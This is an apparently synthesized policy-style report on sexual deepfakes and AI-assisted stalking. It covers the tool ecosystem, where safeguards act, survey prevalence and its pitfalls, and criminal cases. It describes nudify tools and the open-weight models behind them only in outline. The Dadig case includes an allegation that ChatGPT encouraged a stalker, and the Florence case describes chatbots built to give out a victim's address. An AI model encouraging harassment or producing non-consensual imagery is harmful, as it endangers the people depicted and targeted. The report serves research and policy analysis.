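# Safeguards against synthetic intimate imagery and AI-enabled harassment: how well they work

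## How sexual deepfakes are made and spread, and where safeguards act

Synthetic intimate imagery, commonly called sexual deepfakes, is AI-generated or AI-altered nude or sexual imagery of a real, identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Redditor who in 2017 put celebrities' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers, and it now covers synthetic media of every kind, including cloned voices and invented political speeches. Academic papers abbreviate the sexual kind as NSII, SNEACI or AI-generated NCII. Many campaigners avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography", because "pornography" implies that the person shown agreed to take part.

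Sexual deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, taking, sharing or threatening to share real or synthetic intimate images without consent. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) lists older forms of this abuse: upskirt photographs, hidden cameras, "revenge porn", blackmail with intimate pictures, and sexualised photoshopping. People were faking nudes well before AI, but doing it convincingly took skill.

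### What AI added

The first deepfake tools, dominant from about 2017 to 2022, swapped a target's face onto a body in existing footage. They required many pictures of the target and a fair amount of technical knowledge, so a small number of skilled makers produced most of the material, and they mostly targeted female celebrities. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, lowered both requirements. A user can now adapt a downloadable model to a particular person with as few as 20 photographs. With nudify apps, sites and bots, the user only has to upload one photograph of a clothed person and click to get a nude or sexual image. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, counted nearly 200 such programs.

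Sexual deepfakes appear to target non-celebrities more often than they used to. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images. Of the 24,105 synthetic items they identified, 55.8% showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that increase probably comes from the venue, since the best-studied earlier site accepted only celebrity targets and the 4chan board has no such rule. The software that identified celebrities was also only 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. Still, requests for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, which is hard to explain by sorting errors. Le and Döring analysed 134 Reddit posts about specific cases and found that half described the offender as a friend or acquaintance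 and about 28% as a stranger.

### The four steps

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, break the usual process into four steps. The offender obtains a tool, typically a nudify app or site, or a model adapted to sexual content. The offender then obtains photographs of the target, generates the image in private, and distributes it on another service. Each step takes some effort, and there is a gap between making the image and publishing it.

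Making a sexual deepfake can take very little effort. Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten offenders and fifteen victims in Australia in June 2024 for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*. One offender found a site through a web search and had it make the deepfake. Another took photographs from his former partner's Facebook page. Offenders shared the deepfakes through direct messages, dating apps, WhatsApp groups of up to 50 people and, in one case, printed T-shirts. Requiring public platforms to remove images does little to stop people sharing them in most of these ways.

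Some cases never reach the fourth step. Several of the posts Le and Döring studied came from women who had found the pictures on a partner's computer. A threat can also work before any image exists. Eight of the fifteen Australian victims had faced a threat to create one, and four described demands for money. All ten offenders in the Australian study had shared what they made, but a sample of ten volunteers recruited through a research company can't show how many makers keep their images to themselves.

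A generator built into a social network merges the four steps. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, which Musk also owns. A user can reply to someone's photograph with a request, and the edited picture appears in the same thread. The tool is part of the site, the photograph is already there or goes up with the request, and generating the picture also publishes it, so the offender has no time to lose interest or reconsider. But the merger also means that one operator can act at all four steps. It could decline the request, check the output before it appears, or delete it afterwards. Fontana and colleagues argue that such checks need to cover the whole conversation, including images, because a requested change of clothing or pose may look innocent on its own.

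### Where each safeguard acts

An offender depends on a long chain of suppliers, many of whom also serve everyone else. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, mapped that chain from more than a hundred sources, among them academic papers, investigative journalism, terms of service and legislation. They sort the technologies into eleven categories with five roles:

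- Creation: training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces (apps, sites, chatbots) through which people use the models.
- Distribution: the channels on which images circulate.
- Proliferation and discovery: communities that teach newcomers, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructure: developer platforms, which host code and model files, and critical service providers such as cloud hosts.
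- Monetisation: payment processors.

The map has no separate category for the places where offenders find photographs. With that step added, the safeguards match the steps of the process roughly as follows.

| Step | What the offender relies on | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a tool | Models and interfaces, and the search engines, app stores, advertisers, hosts and payment firms behind them | Bans on nudify tools; pressure on their suppliers; limits built into downloadable models before release |
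| Obtain photographs | Social media profiles, school pictures, private messages | Keeping pictures private; altering them before posting so that generators handle them badly |
| Generate | A hosted or open-weight model | Refusals and filters |
| Distribute | Social networks, messaging apps, dedicated sites | Hash matching; notice and removal; checks for watermarks and provenance metadata |

Safeguards at the generation step depend mainly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse requests, filter results and keep logs. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify, and once it is on a user's own computer, no provider can block requests or filter results. In the 4chan sample, the open-weight Stable Diffusion family accounted for over 40% of images, and Wan, another open-weight model, for two thirds of videos.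 Developers can filter sexual material out of the training data, or try to erase sexual concepts from the model before release. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that the usual techniques of this kind assume a cooperative operator, which this abuse tends to lack.

Several safeguards are added at one step and take effect at a later one. A watermark is a signal hidden in generated content that a detector can read, and provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. The generator adds both at the third step, but they have no effect until someone checks for them at the fourth. Owners can also make protective alterations to a photograph before posting it, which matter only if someone later feeds the picture to a generator.

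Hash matching and removal both happen after an image exists. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image, so platforms can recognise copies of a picture that a victim has already reported. Notice-and-removal rules require a platform to take content down after a valid request. Criminal and civil liability applies to the person rather than to any single step, but it is meant to deter people from taking the first one.

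American law focuses on the individual offender and the last step. Only five of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly addressed technology companies. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, so it covers one of the eleven categories.

Nudify sites generally do not disclose which model they run, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced sites to their models. Nobody can therefore say how many of these sites would stop working if the developers of a particular open-weight model had protected it better.

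### Harms to victims, and why they do not depend on belief

Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people for a 2021 study of image-based sexual abuse in general. As Fontana and colleagues summarise it, the harms went well beyond the initial distress, to ruptured social lives, isolation and a sense of existential threat. Accounts of sexual deepfakes are similar. In posts that Le and Döring studied closely, one student described fear and embarrassment after images of her circulated, and a woman whose partner had secretly made such images of her described shock, betrayal and physical distress.

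Other people change their behaviour to avoid becoming victims. Ding and colleagues describe women and girls withdrawing from online spaces, and schools in Australia and South Korea have let pupils take their photographs out of the yearbook. Where stigma around sexuality is strong, the consequences can spread through a whole family. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that a single image can lead to family intervention, exclusion from institutions and lasting damage to a woman's reputation. Deepfakes also harm the people whose bodies makers reuse. In *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), Anne Craanen of the research institute ISD describes "embodied harms", including body dysmorphia and self-censorship. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and from people who chose to post, so it shows what kinds of harm occur but is a poor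 guide to how often.

Offenders often say that a sexual deepfake does no harm because it is fake. One of the Australian offenders thought an image was harmful if it passed for real, but not if it was "clearly done as a joke". Flynn and colleagues report that similar reasoning kept sexual deepfakes out of the image-abuse laws of England and Wales until 2023.

Qiwei and colleagues distinguish harm to viewers from harm to the person depicted. A cloned voice in a scam harms the person it deceives, so revealing that the voice is fake ends the deception. A sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts by using her likeness without her consent, and labeling it "AI-generated" doesn't stop it from circulating. Forums that trade in these images already routinely label them as fake. In a 2024 case, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, likewise found a label inappropriate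 because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images.

Most technical research on deepfake defences has focused on problems other than sexual imagery. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited papers on these defences and found that 34 never mentioned sexual imagery, five mentioned it in passing and none designed a method for it. Raza (2026) likewise argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that the field spent years preparing for large-scale deception with fakes of public figures, while intimate images made by victims' peers became one of the main harms.

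Some harms are worse when people believe the image is real. One Australian victim's friend threatened to pass off an edited picture as one she had sent him, which would work only if others were fooled. Proof that the picture was fake would help her, but it would do much less for someone whose classmates already know an image is synthetic and share it anyway.

Philosophers have also asked whether making a sexual deepfake is wrong even if nobody else ever sees it. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses Carl Öhman's case in which B makes a pornographic deepfake of A, and neither A nor anyone else can ever find out. A suffers no distress or loss of reputation, yet Öhman thinks most people would say that B has done something wrong. He explains this by arguing that such images belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this accounts for much of the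 seriousness of real cases, but replies that a deepfake of a rich and privileged man would wrong him too. On Kirkpatrick's account, B wrongs A by taking over A's authority to decide how others may use A's likeness. People who regard a private deepfake as a sexual fantasy aided by technology may not share the intuition that B has done wrong, and Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate with them.

*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates harms that require distribution from the breach of sexual privacy, which happens when the content is generated. If this distinction is right, even instant removal comes too late to prevent part of the harm.

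### Requests refused, images removed, people victimised

Three measures of success are easy to confuse: the refusal rate, the number of images removed and the number of people victimised. The refusal rate is the share of abusive requests that a system declines. It is the easiest to obtain, because a researcher can send test requests and count the refusals, but it covers only one system and doesn't show what people do after being refused. The number of images removed measures a platform's clean-up work. It rises when abuse increases but also when reporting gets easier, and it excludes images in private chats. Refusals and removals matter only so far as they reduce the number of people victimised.

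A generator can refuse most requests for sexual deepfakes and still protect few victims, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hundred people each try to make a sexual image of a different acquaintance, and the first generator they try refuses 95 of them. Eighty of the 95 then succeed with another tool. The first generator has a refusal rate of 95%, but there are 85 victims. If platforms later remove 60 of the pictures, some victims are spared further exposure, but the number of victims doesn't change. That number depends on how many refused users go to another tool, which criminologists call displacement.

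Real data rarely allow this calculation. Fontana and colleagues found 1,526 conversations from February and March 2026 in which a user asked Grok for synthetic intimate imagery and got it, about 3% of the image-producing conversations they could analyse. They could not calculate a refusal rate, because they looked only at conversations in which Grok produced an image, which excluded outright refusals. The number of victims is also unclear, since some conversations had several targets and the same person could appear in many. Collection began weeks after X announced new restrictions on Grok in January 2026, and there was no comparable earlier sample, so they could not tell whether the restrictions had reduced the production of such imagery.

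Researchers can measure victimization directly by surveying the same kind of population before and after a safeguard takes effect, ideally alongside a similar population without it. Qiwei and colleagues call for measures that test whether abuse falls, and Ding and colleagues list the knock-on effects of interventions among the questions still to study. Even a good survey would miss victims who don't know that an image of them exists.

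## How common sexual deepfakes are

In 2023, about 2% of adults across ten countries said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake video of them. In 2024, about 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Roughly 2% to 3% of adults admit to doing something similar to someone else, and many more have looked at such images. These survey figures are all uncertain, because a few careless answers can inflate rates this low, and the rates miss victims who never find out.

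The numbers of victims, offenders, viewers and images in circulation are different quantities, and nobody can calculate one from another. In *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British police forces, mentions one maker who had posted over 1,800 videos. Those videos might all show the same woman or each show a different one, and each might have ten viewers or a million.

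### What adults report

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States in May and June 2023. The polling firm YouGov drew the respondents from its panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the results to match each population. Respondents first answered questions about image-based sexual abuse since the age of 18. Those who reported an experience with digitally altered images then said whether the content was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The figure counts only people who answered yes to that last question, so it excludes those who weren't sure and those whose case involved only still pictures, which are what most nudify tools produce.

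By this measure, 2.2% of adults were victims. Some 1.2% said someone had made a video of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to, and these groups overlap. Australia had the highest rate of victims (3.7%), followed by South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%). Another figure covers perpetrators: 1.8% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such a video. Viewing was more common: 6.2% had watched sexual deepfakes of celebrities and 2.9% had watched ones of ordinary people. But the survey asked about viewing only if people already knew something about the subject (28%), so the viewing figures leave out those who had seen such videos without knowing what they were.

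Older kinds of abuse were much more common in the same sample. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 22.6% of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, about ten times the deepfake figure.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later survey by Umbach and others, this time about offenders and viewers. The market research company Sago recruited 7,231 adults from its online panels, about 2,400 each from Australia, the UK and the US. One question was how many times, since turning 18, respondents had posted, sent or shown a "fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. Both photographs and videos counted. Of the respondents, 3.2% said they had used AI to make such an image, or had shared or threatened to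 share an AI-made one. A further 1.4% had done the same with images altered without AI, and 0.3% had threatened someone with an image that didn't exist.

The national rates were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Their simple average is about 4%, so the pooled 3.2% must be weighted by population, which means it mostly reflects the US rate.

People who made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while those who shared them most often said they did it "for fun/as a joke". However, 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers were motivated by money. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners. Each of these percentages is based on a few hundred people at most. Motives matter for safeguards because someone who makes or shares a deepfake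 as a joke may give up at the first obstacle more readily than someone who wants to ruin an ex's reputation.

The 18% who had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes mostly gave curiosity as their reason, ahead of sexual gratification and amusement.

In April 2025, Desroches, Hull and colleagues surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the consultancy Crest Advisory. British police commissioned the survey, and the National Police Chiefs' Council published the results that November as *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*. Of the respondents, 5% had made a deepfake of any kind. Among those makers, 34% had made a sexual deepfake of someone they knew (1.7% of the sample, or about 29 people), and 14% had made one of someone they didn't know. At most, then, 2.4% of the sample had made a sexual deepfake, well below the 6.1% that Umbach and her co-authors found in the UK.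 Their figure also includes people who only shared sexual deepfakes or threatened to, which may explain some of the gap, as may the different survey panels.

Jacob Paul reports for the radio station LBC that 7% of respondents to the police survey had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake, about three times the ten-country figure.

### What teenagers report

For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 online in September and October 2024. Six per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made deepfake nudes of them. The rate reached 10% among younger teenage boys and among young adult women. Two per cent, or 24 people, said they had made such an image of someone else, and about three quarters of those 24 had targeted girls or women.

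The communications firm Burson surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Of these teens, 44% said they had seen sexual content they believed to be AI-generated. That category is much wider than sexual deepfakes because it includes invented people, cartoon characters and merely suggestive pictures. Among the 44%, three quarters had seen such content showing fictional characters, 64% had seen it showing celebrities, and 79% had seen at least some of it by accident.

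Of that 44%, 24% had seen content showing themselves or someone they knew (about 11% of all teenagers), and 11% had seen content showing themselves (about 5% of all teenagers). The subheading of Common Sense Media's (2026) announcement gave the 24% as "almost a quarter" without saying what group it was a share of, so a reader would take it to mean a quarter of all teenagers. The 8% who had made AI sexual content is not an offender rate, since some had made pictures of fictional characters or of themselves.

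Other surveys of young people ask whether they know of a case. Common Sense Media cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes showing someone connected with their school. In Thorn's survey, 13% personally knew someone who had been a target before turning 18. These surveys show how many young people know of a case, but they can't show how many victims there are, because many people may know of the same one. If one girl in a school of 1,000 is a victim and everyone hears about it, 999 other pupils can truthfully say yes.

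| Survey | Sample | Victims | Offenders | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries, 2023 | 2.2% (videos only) | 1.8% | 6.2% of celebrities; 2.9% of ordinary people |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20, 2024 | 6% | 2% (making only) | not measured |
| Desroches and colleagues | 1,700 people aged 16+, England and Wales, 2025 | 7% | at most 2.4% (making only) | 21% named a sexual deepfake of a stranger, 14% one of someone they knew |
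| Later survey by Umbach and others, from Hedrih | 7,231 adults, Australia, UK and US | not reported | 3.2% | 18% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17, 2025 | about 5% had seen one of themselves | 8% had made AI sexual content of any kind | 44% had seen AI sexual content of any kind |

### How a few wrong answers distort a low rate

A small rate of false answers could account for nearly half of the 2.2% who answered yes in the ten-country survey. Suppose every real victim answers yes, and so do 1% of people who have never been victims, because they misread the question, click at random or think it's funny. In a sample of 10,000 with 121 victims, 99 of the other 9,879 people would also say yes. That makes 220 yes answers, or 2.2%, when the true rate is 1.2%.

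The general formula is short. Call the observed rate *o*, the share of non-victims who wrongly say yes *f*, and the share of victims who say yes *s*. The true rate is then (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With an observed rate of 2.2%, modest changes in the two unknowns move the answer a long way:

| Non-victims who wrongly say yes | Victims who say yes | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.2% |
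| 2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 50% | 4.4% |

Umbach and colleagues give a confidence interval of 1.8% to 2.6%, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for false reports. False reports distort estimates of common experiences much less. If 1% of non-victims wrongly reported image-based sexual abuse in general, correcting for this would lower the 22.6% estimate only to 21.8%.

The multi-step questions in the ten-country survey offer some protection against random clickers, who are unlikely to say yes at every step, but not against people who say yes to everything.

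Many of the 7% who said in the police survey that they had appeared in a sexual deepfake probably misunderstood the question or were not describing a real case. According to Paul, 51% of them also said they had told the police, which is about 3.6% of the sample. England and Wales have roughly 50 million people aged 16 and over, so if the answers were accurate, about 1.8 million of them would have gone to the police about a sexual deepfake. Yet the NPCC calls intimate image abuse "vastly under-reported" and notes that only 4% of people who contacted the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline had also gone to the police. The helpline also deals with real images, and its callers may be unusual, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain fully.

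Misunderstanding is a particular risk when surveys ask children about deepfakes. In a June 2024 survey of UK families by Internet Matters (2024), an online-safety organisation, 61% of children didn't know or understand the term "deepfake". Researchers usually define the term, but a child who first meets the idea in a questionnaire may well apply it to a filter or a cartoon.

### Victims who don't know, and people who join panels

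Surveys can also undercount victims, because someone who makes a deepfake for himself has little reason to tell the person in it. In Thorn's survey, 27% of the 24 makers said they had never shown the images to anyone. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits the accounts of women who came across pictures of themselves on a partner's computer. Umbach and colleagues add that makers often share such material in closed communities that the victim never sees. Victims' not knowing is a bigger problem for deepfakes than for most older forms of abuse, because the maker doesn't need the victim to be present or to have taken a picture for someone else.

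How researchers recruit respondents can raise or lower the rates they find. YouGov, Sago and the firms that supplied Common Sense Media's sample all draw on people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. Quotas and weights can make such a sample match the population on age, gender and region, but they can't correct for how much time respondents spend online, or for an interest in the topic that makes them more likely to finish. Umbach and colleagues noticed that an unusually high share of their South Korean respondents were bisexual, which they took as a sign of self-selection. Since LGBTQ+ people in the same survey reported more image-based abuse, South Korea's high victimisation rate may partly reflect who answered. Victims may also avoid a survey on a painful subject, which would lower the rate.

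Common Sense Media reports a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, which is what the textbook formula gives for a random sample of 1,314 and doesn't account for any of these problems. Parents also received the invitation first and then handed the device to their child, so a teenager who had made such images had a reason to deny it.

### Counts of reports, images and downloads

Hotlines and websites produce larger and more precise numbers than surveys, but they don't count victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for child sexual abuse material, assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 of them, 7% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Those totals cover all kinds of abuse material, most of it unrelated to AI. The IWF first encountered AI-generated videos in early 2024, and their quality has risen steeply since then,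 according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Even a count of AI material alone wouldn't show the number of victims, because one report can concern a single picture or a site full of them, the same child can appear in many reports, and the total rises when analysts search harder.

Most victims of image-based abuse are missing from such counts. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% of victims had made some kind of report, including to a platform, and 30.9% had told nobody.

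Downloads and visits are even less direct measures of how many people are victims. One download can lead to no pictures, or to hundreds of the same person, though the British online-safety charity SWGfL, in *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, takes nearly 15 million downloads of 35,000 AI models as a sign of how common this abuse is. The publication Indicator found that ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, but many of those visitors presumably came back several times, and others left without uploading anything. Traffic to a single site can also be a poor guide to the overall trend. One of the most prominent sites had more than twice its average traffic for the previous winter and spring, while total visits to the ten sites had risen only 4% in six months.

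### Where the growth percentages come from

The most quoted statistic is that deepfake videos increased by 550% between 2019 and 2023. Euronews (2023) reported it in October 2023, and UN News (2026) repeated it in March 2026, along with the claims that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and 99% of those show women. After members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted these numbers in January 2026, FactCheckNI traced them to reports by two security companies. Deeptrace (later Sensity) counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 in 2019. Security Hero counted 95,820 in 2023.

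The arithmetic is right, since 95,820 is about 553% more than 14,678. FactCheckNI rated the claims as supported by evidence, with the caveat that the technology is changing fast. The rating fairly reflects what the companies published, but the percentage is a poor measure of growth because it compares counts from two different companies, and each count includes only the videos that company found.

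New Zealand's Classification Office cites Sensity's estimate that roughly 85,000 deepfake videos were circulating at the end of 2020, between the dates of the other two counts. The companies probably searched differently, because if all three counts were comparable, the number would have risen almost sixfold in little more than a year and then by only 13% over the next three, just as diffusion models were making deepfakes far easier to produce. Either way, the 550% increase is not evidence of a surge after 2020, though people usually read it that way. The counts also leave out still images and anything people shared privately, so they miss most of what nudify tools produce.

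A second figure for the growth of sexual deepfakes, 1,780%, is harder to trace. The NPCC gives it for 2019 to 2024 without a source, and a magazine article, *Deconstructing deepfake abuse* (Ali, 2025), gives the same percentage for 2019 to 2023. If the starting point is Deeptrace's 14,678 videos, the figure implies about 276,000, nearly three times Security Hero's count for 2023. Because the two growth estimates differ this much over nearly the same years, neither should guide policy.

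The 99% figure is the share of women among the people shown in sexual deepfake videos that companies found on public sites, many of whom were actresses and singers. It is often misquoted as the share of women among all victims.

### Who is targeted and who offends

In the ten-country survey, men were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made a sexual deepfake video of them (1.6% against 0.7%) or threatened them with one (1.6% against 0.8%). The difference in reports of someone sharing such a video was not statistically significant. In the later Umbach survey, people who admitted sharing deepfakes also said more often that the images showed men (56%) than women (41%).

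Umbach and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch with the websites. Extortionists often threaten men in private with images that never appear on a public site, and the famous women who dominate those sites rarely answer surveys. False answers may also contribute. If young men are more likely to answer such questions as a joke, they would be overcounted among both victims and offenders, which would fit the data. Nobody has tested how much each explanation contributes, so the share of victims who are women is still uncertain.

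The evidence on harm is clearer. Men and women reported image-based abuse in general at the same overall rate, but women reported worse effects. In a 2026 overview, Döring and Le attribute this difference to sexual double standards, under which a fabricated picture threatens a woman's reputation in a way it rarely threatens a man's. Their study of Reddit posts found that victims and bystanders were mostly women. Young people and LGBTQ+ people reported more image-based abuse than others.

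Across surveys, offenders are more often men. In the ten-country survey, 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women said they had made a sexual deepfake, and among American teenagers, 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI sexual content of some kind. In the later Umbach survey, 29% of men and 8% of women had deliberately viewed deepfakes. Younger adults, people with a disability and non-white respondents offended more often in that survey, though the racial difference disappeared in the UK once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

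Most people disapprove of sexual deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues asked whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely), and every average was above zero. Respondents judged sharing a deepfake more harshly than watching one, and secretly filming someone more harshly than making a deepfake of them. Whether the target was a celebrity or an ordinary person made almost no difference. Among American teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 82% thought that making it of someone without their permission should be illegal, although 23% considered such content less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

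The NPCC presented its own survey more alarmingly, reporting that one in four people saw nothing wrong with making and sharing non-consensual sexual deepfakes or felt neutral about it, which are quite different views. When asked about a person who makes an intimate deepfake of a partner and shares it after an argument, 13% of respondents thought this should be both legal and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral. Desroches and colleagues found that people who accepted such behaviour were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography and to hold misogynistic views. The law can't deter people who don't know about it, and only 14% of respondents knew the current law on deepfakes.

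### Change over time

None of these surveys has asked the same questions of the same kind of sample in two different years, and comparisons between them show no consistent trend. In the US, 2.6% of adults admitted to offending both in 2023 and in the later Umbach survey, even though the later survey included still images. In Australia the rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) found that 8% of 1,403 UK adults had made a deepfake of some kind, and a year later the police survey found 5% in England and Wales. Such comparisons tell us little, because results differ widely even within one year. In 2023, Security Hero found that 48% of American men had seen deepfake pornography, while 9.9% of men in the ten-country survey said they had watched it of celebrities.

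Sexual deepfake abuse has very probably grown since 2019, because the tools have become much easier to use. No survey can show how fast it has grown or whether it is still growing.

The existing questions would also be bad at detecting a fall in sexual deepfakes. They ask whether something has happened ever, or since the age of 18, so a person who was a victim in 2023 will still answer yes in 2030, and the lifetime rate would barely move for years even if all sexual deepfakes stopped tomorrow. Testing a safeguard requires a question about the past twelve months, but the one-year rate is lower than the lifetime rate, so wrong answers would distort it even more.

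Measuring a safeguard's effect would also take large samples. Even if the yearly rate were as high as 2.2%, researchers would need to survey about 2,100 people before the safeguard and 2,100 after it to detect a halving of that rate under the usual statistical standards. To detect a cut of one fifth, they would need nearly 16,000 each time, about as many as Umbach and colleagues surveyed across ten countries.

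## AI-assisted stalking and harassment

Stalking is repeated, unwanted behaviour towards a particular person that frightens or seriously distresses them. Cyberstalking is stalking by phone, email, social media or other online services. US federal law requires a "course of conduct", meaning at least two acts, so sending a sexual deepfake once would not normally count. In several recent prosecutions, though, such images came with months of calls, threats and false accounts.

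AI can help a stalker in at least five ways. It can fabricate images of the victim, write messages in bulk, and help him find out where she lives. It can impersonate her, either with a clone of her voice or with a chatbot that answers strangers in her name. A chatbot can also agree with whatever he believes about her, which may encourage him to continue.

### James Strahler

Prosecutors believe that James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes a campaign against at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. Strahler sent them real and AI-generated nude images of themselves. He made pornographic videos that showed one woman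 with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He also left voicemails threatening rape and mentioned the victims' home addresses in his threats.

Strahler also made sexual images of children, using the faces of boys from his community. He posted more than 700 images, some of real victims and some of animated people, on a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone as showing nudity, morphed child abuse material or violence. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports more than 3,000 abuse images on his devices. That figure apparently combines the two counts, but the second includes images that showed only nudity.

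The police knew about Strahler for months before he stopped. Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) cites an affidavit saying that one victim reported him in January 2025 and obtained a protective order, and he was soon out of jail. In April she contacted the police again because her co-workers had received images of her. Officers seized his phone, and he admitted sending the messages. Two more victims came forward in June, and police arrested him again that month. Kristen Winter, a detective on the case, says in A&E's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted* that Ohio had no sextortion law at the time, so police could charge him only with a misdemeanour in January. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, so Strahler's conviction under it implies that he was still publishing images weeks after officers took his phone.

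The phone had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on it. The Justice Department doesn't say which of them made the images or whether any refused his requests. He may have switched tools after each refusal, or he may just have liked trying new ones. Either way, a refusal by any one provider was unlikely to stop him.

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene representations of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. On 8 September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to WHIO-TV. Most of that term probably reflects the first two offences, since A&E reports that the maximum penalties under the Take It Down Act are two years for images of adults and three for images of minors.

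Stalkers who don't use AI can also continue stalking after an arrest. The Justice Department's *Chicago Man Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison* (2026) describes a man police arrested for following another victim home while he was on bond. The case doesn't appear to have involved AI.

### Chatbots that impersonate and chatbots that encourage

James Florence, of Massachusetts, had stalked women and girls he knew for about 15 years before he began using a chatbot to do so. He admitted the details in the Justice Department's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). In late 2008 or early 2009 he contacted a girl of about 15 through an anonymous MySpace account, and roughly a year later he was circulating pictures of her face on nude or semi-nude bodies. Over the following years he broke into victims' accounts, opened fake ones in their names and published their addresses. In 2017 he posted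 an advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from one of them.

Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence created at least three chatbots on two platforms with that woman's name, picture and personal details. If a stranger asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real address and invite him over. Florence had been impersonating women by hand for more than a decade, and the chatbots let him do it with many strangers at once without being at the keyboard.

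A judge sentenced Florence to nine years in July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he had used 62 accounts to share thousands of fake sexual images. Prosecutors describe the images as "AI-generated or photoshopped" without saying how many were of each kind. Some strangers who saw the images threatened to send them to a victim's friends and family unless she provided real ones. Many of the women were still getting threatening messages from strangers who had seen the images when Florence went to prison.

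The Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) accuses Brett Dadig, a podcaster from a suburb of Pittsburgh, of harassing 11 women from five states. According to prosecutors, he followed a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms, then threatened them online, turned up at their homes and tried to get them fired. When gyms banned him or people reported him to the police in one city, he allegedly moved to another. He is also accused of violating two of the women's protection orders. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT, which Dadig described as his "therapist" and "best friend". Prosecutors alleged that it had encouraged him to keep making his podcast despite his critics and to visit more gyms.

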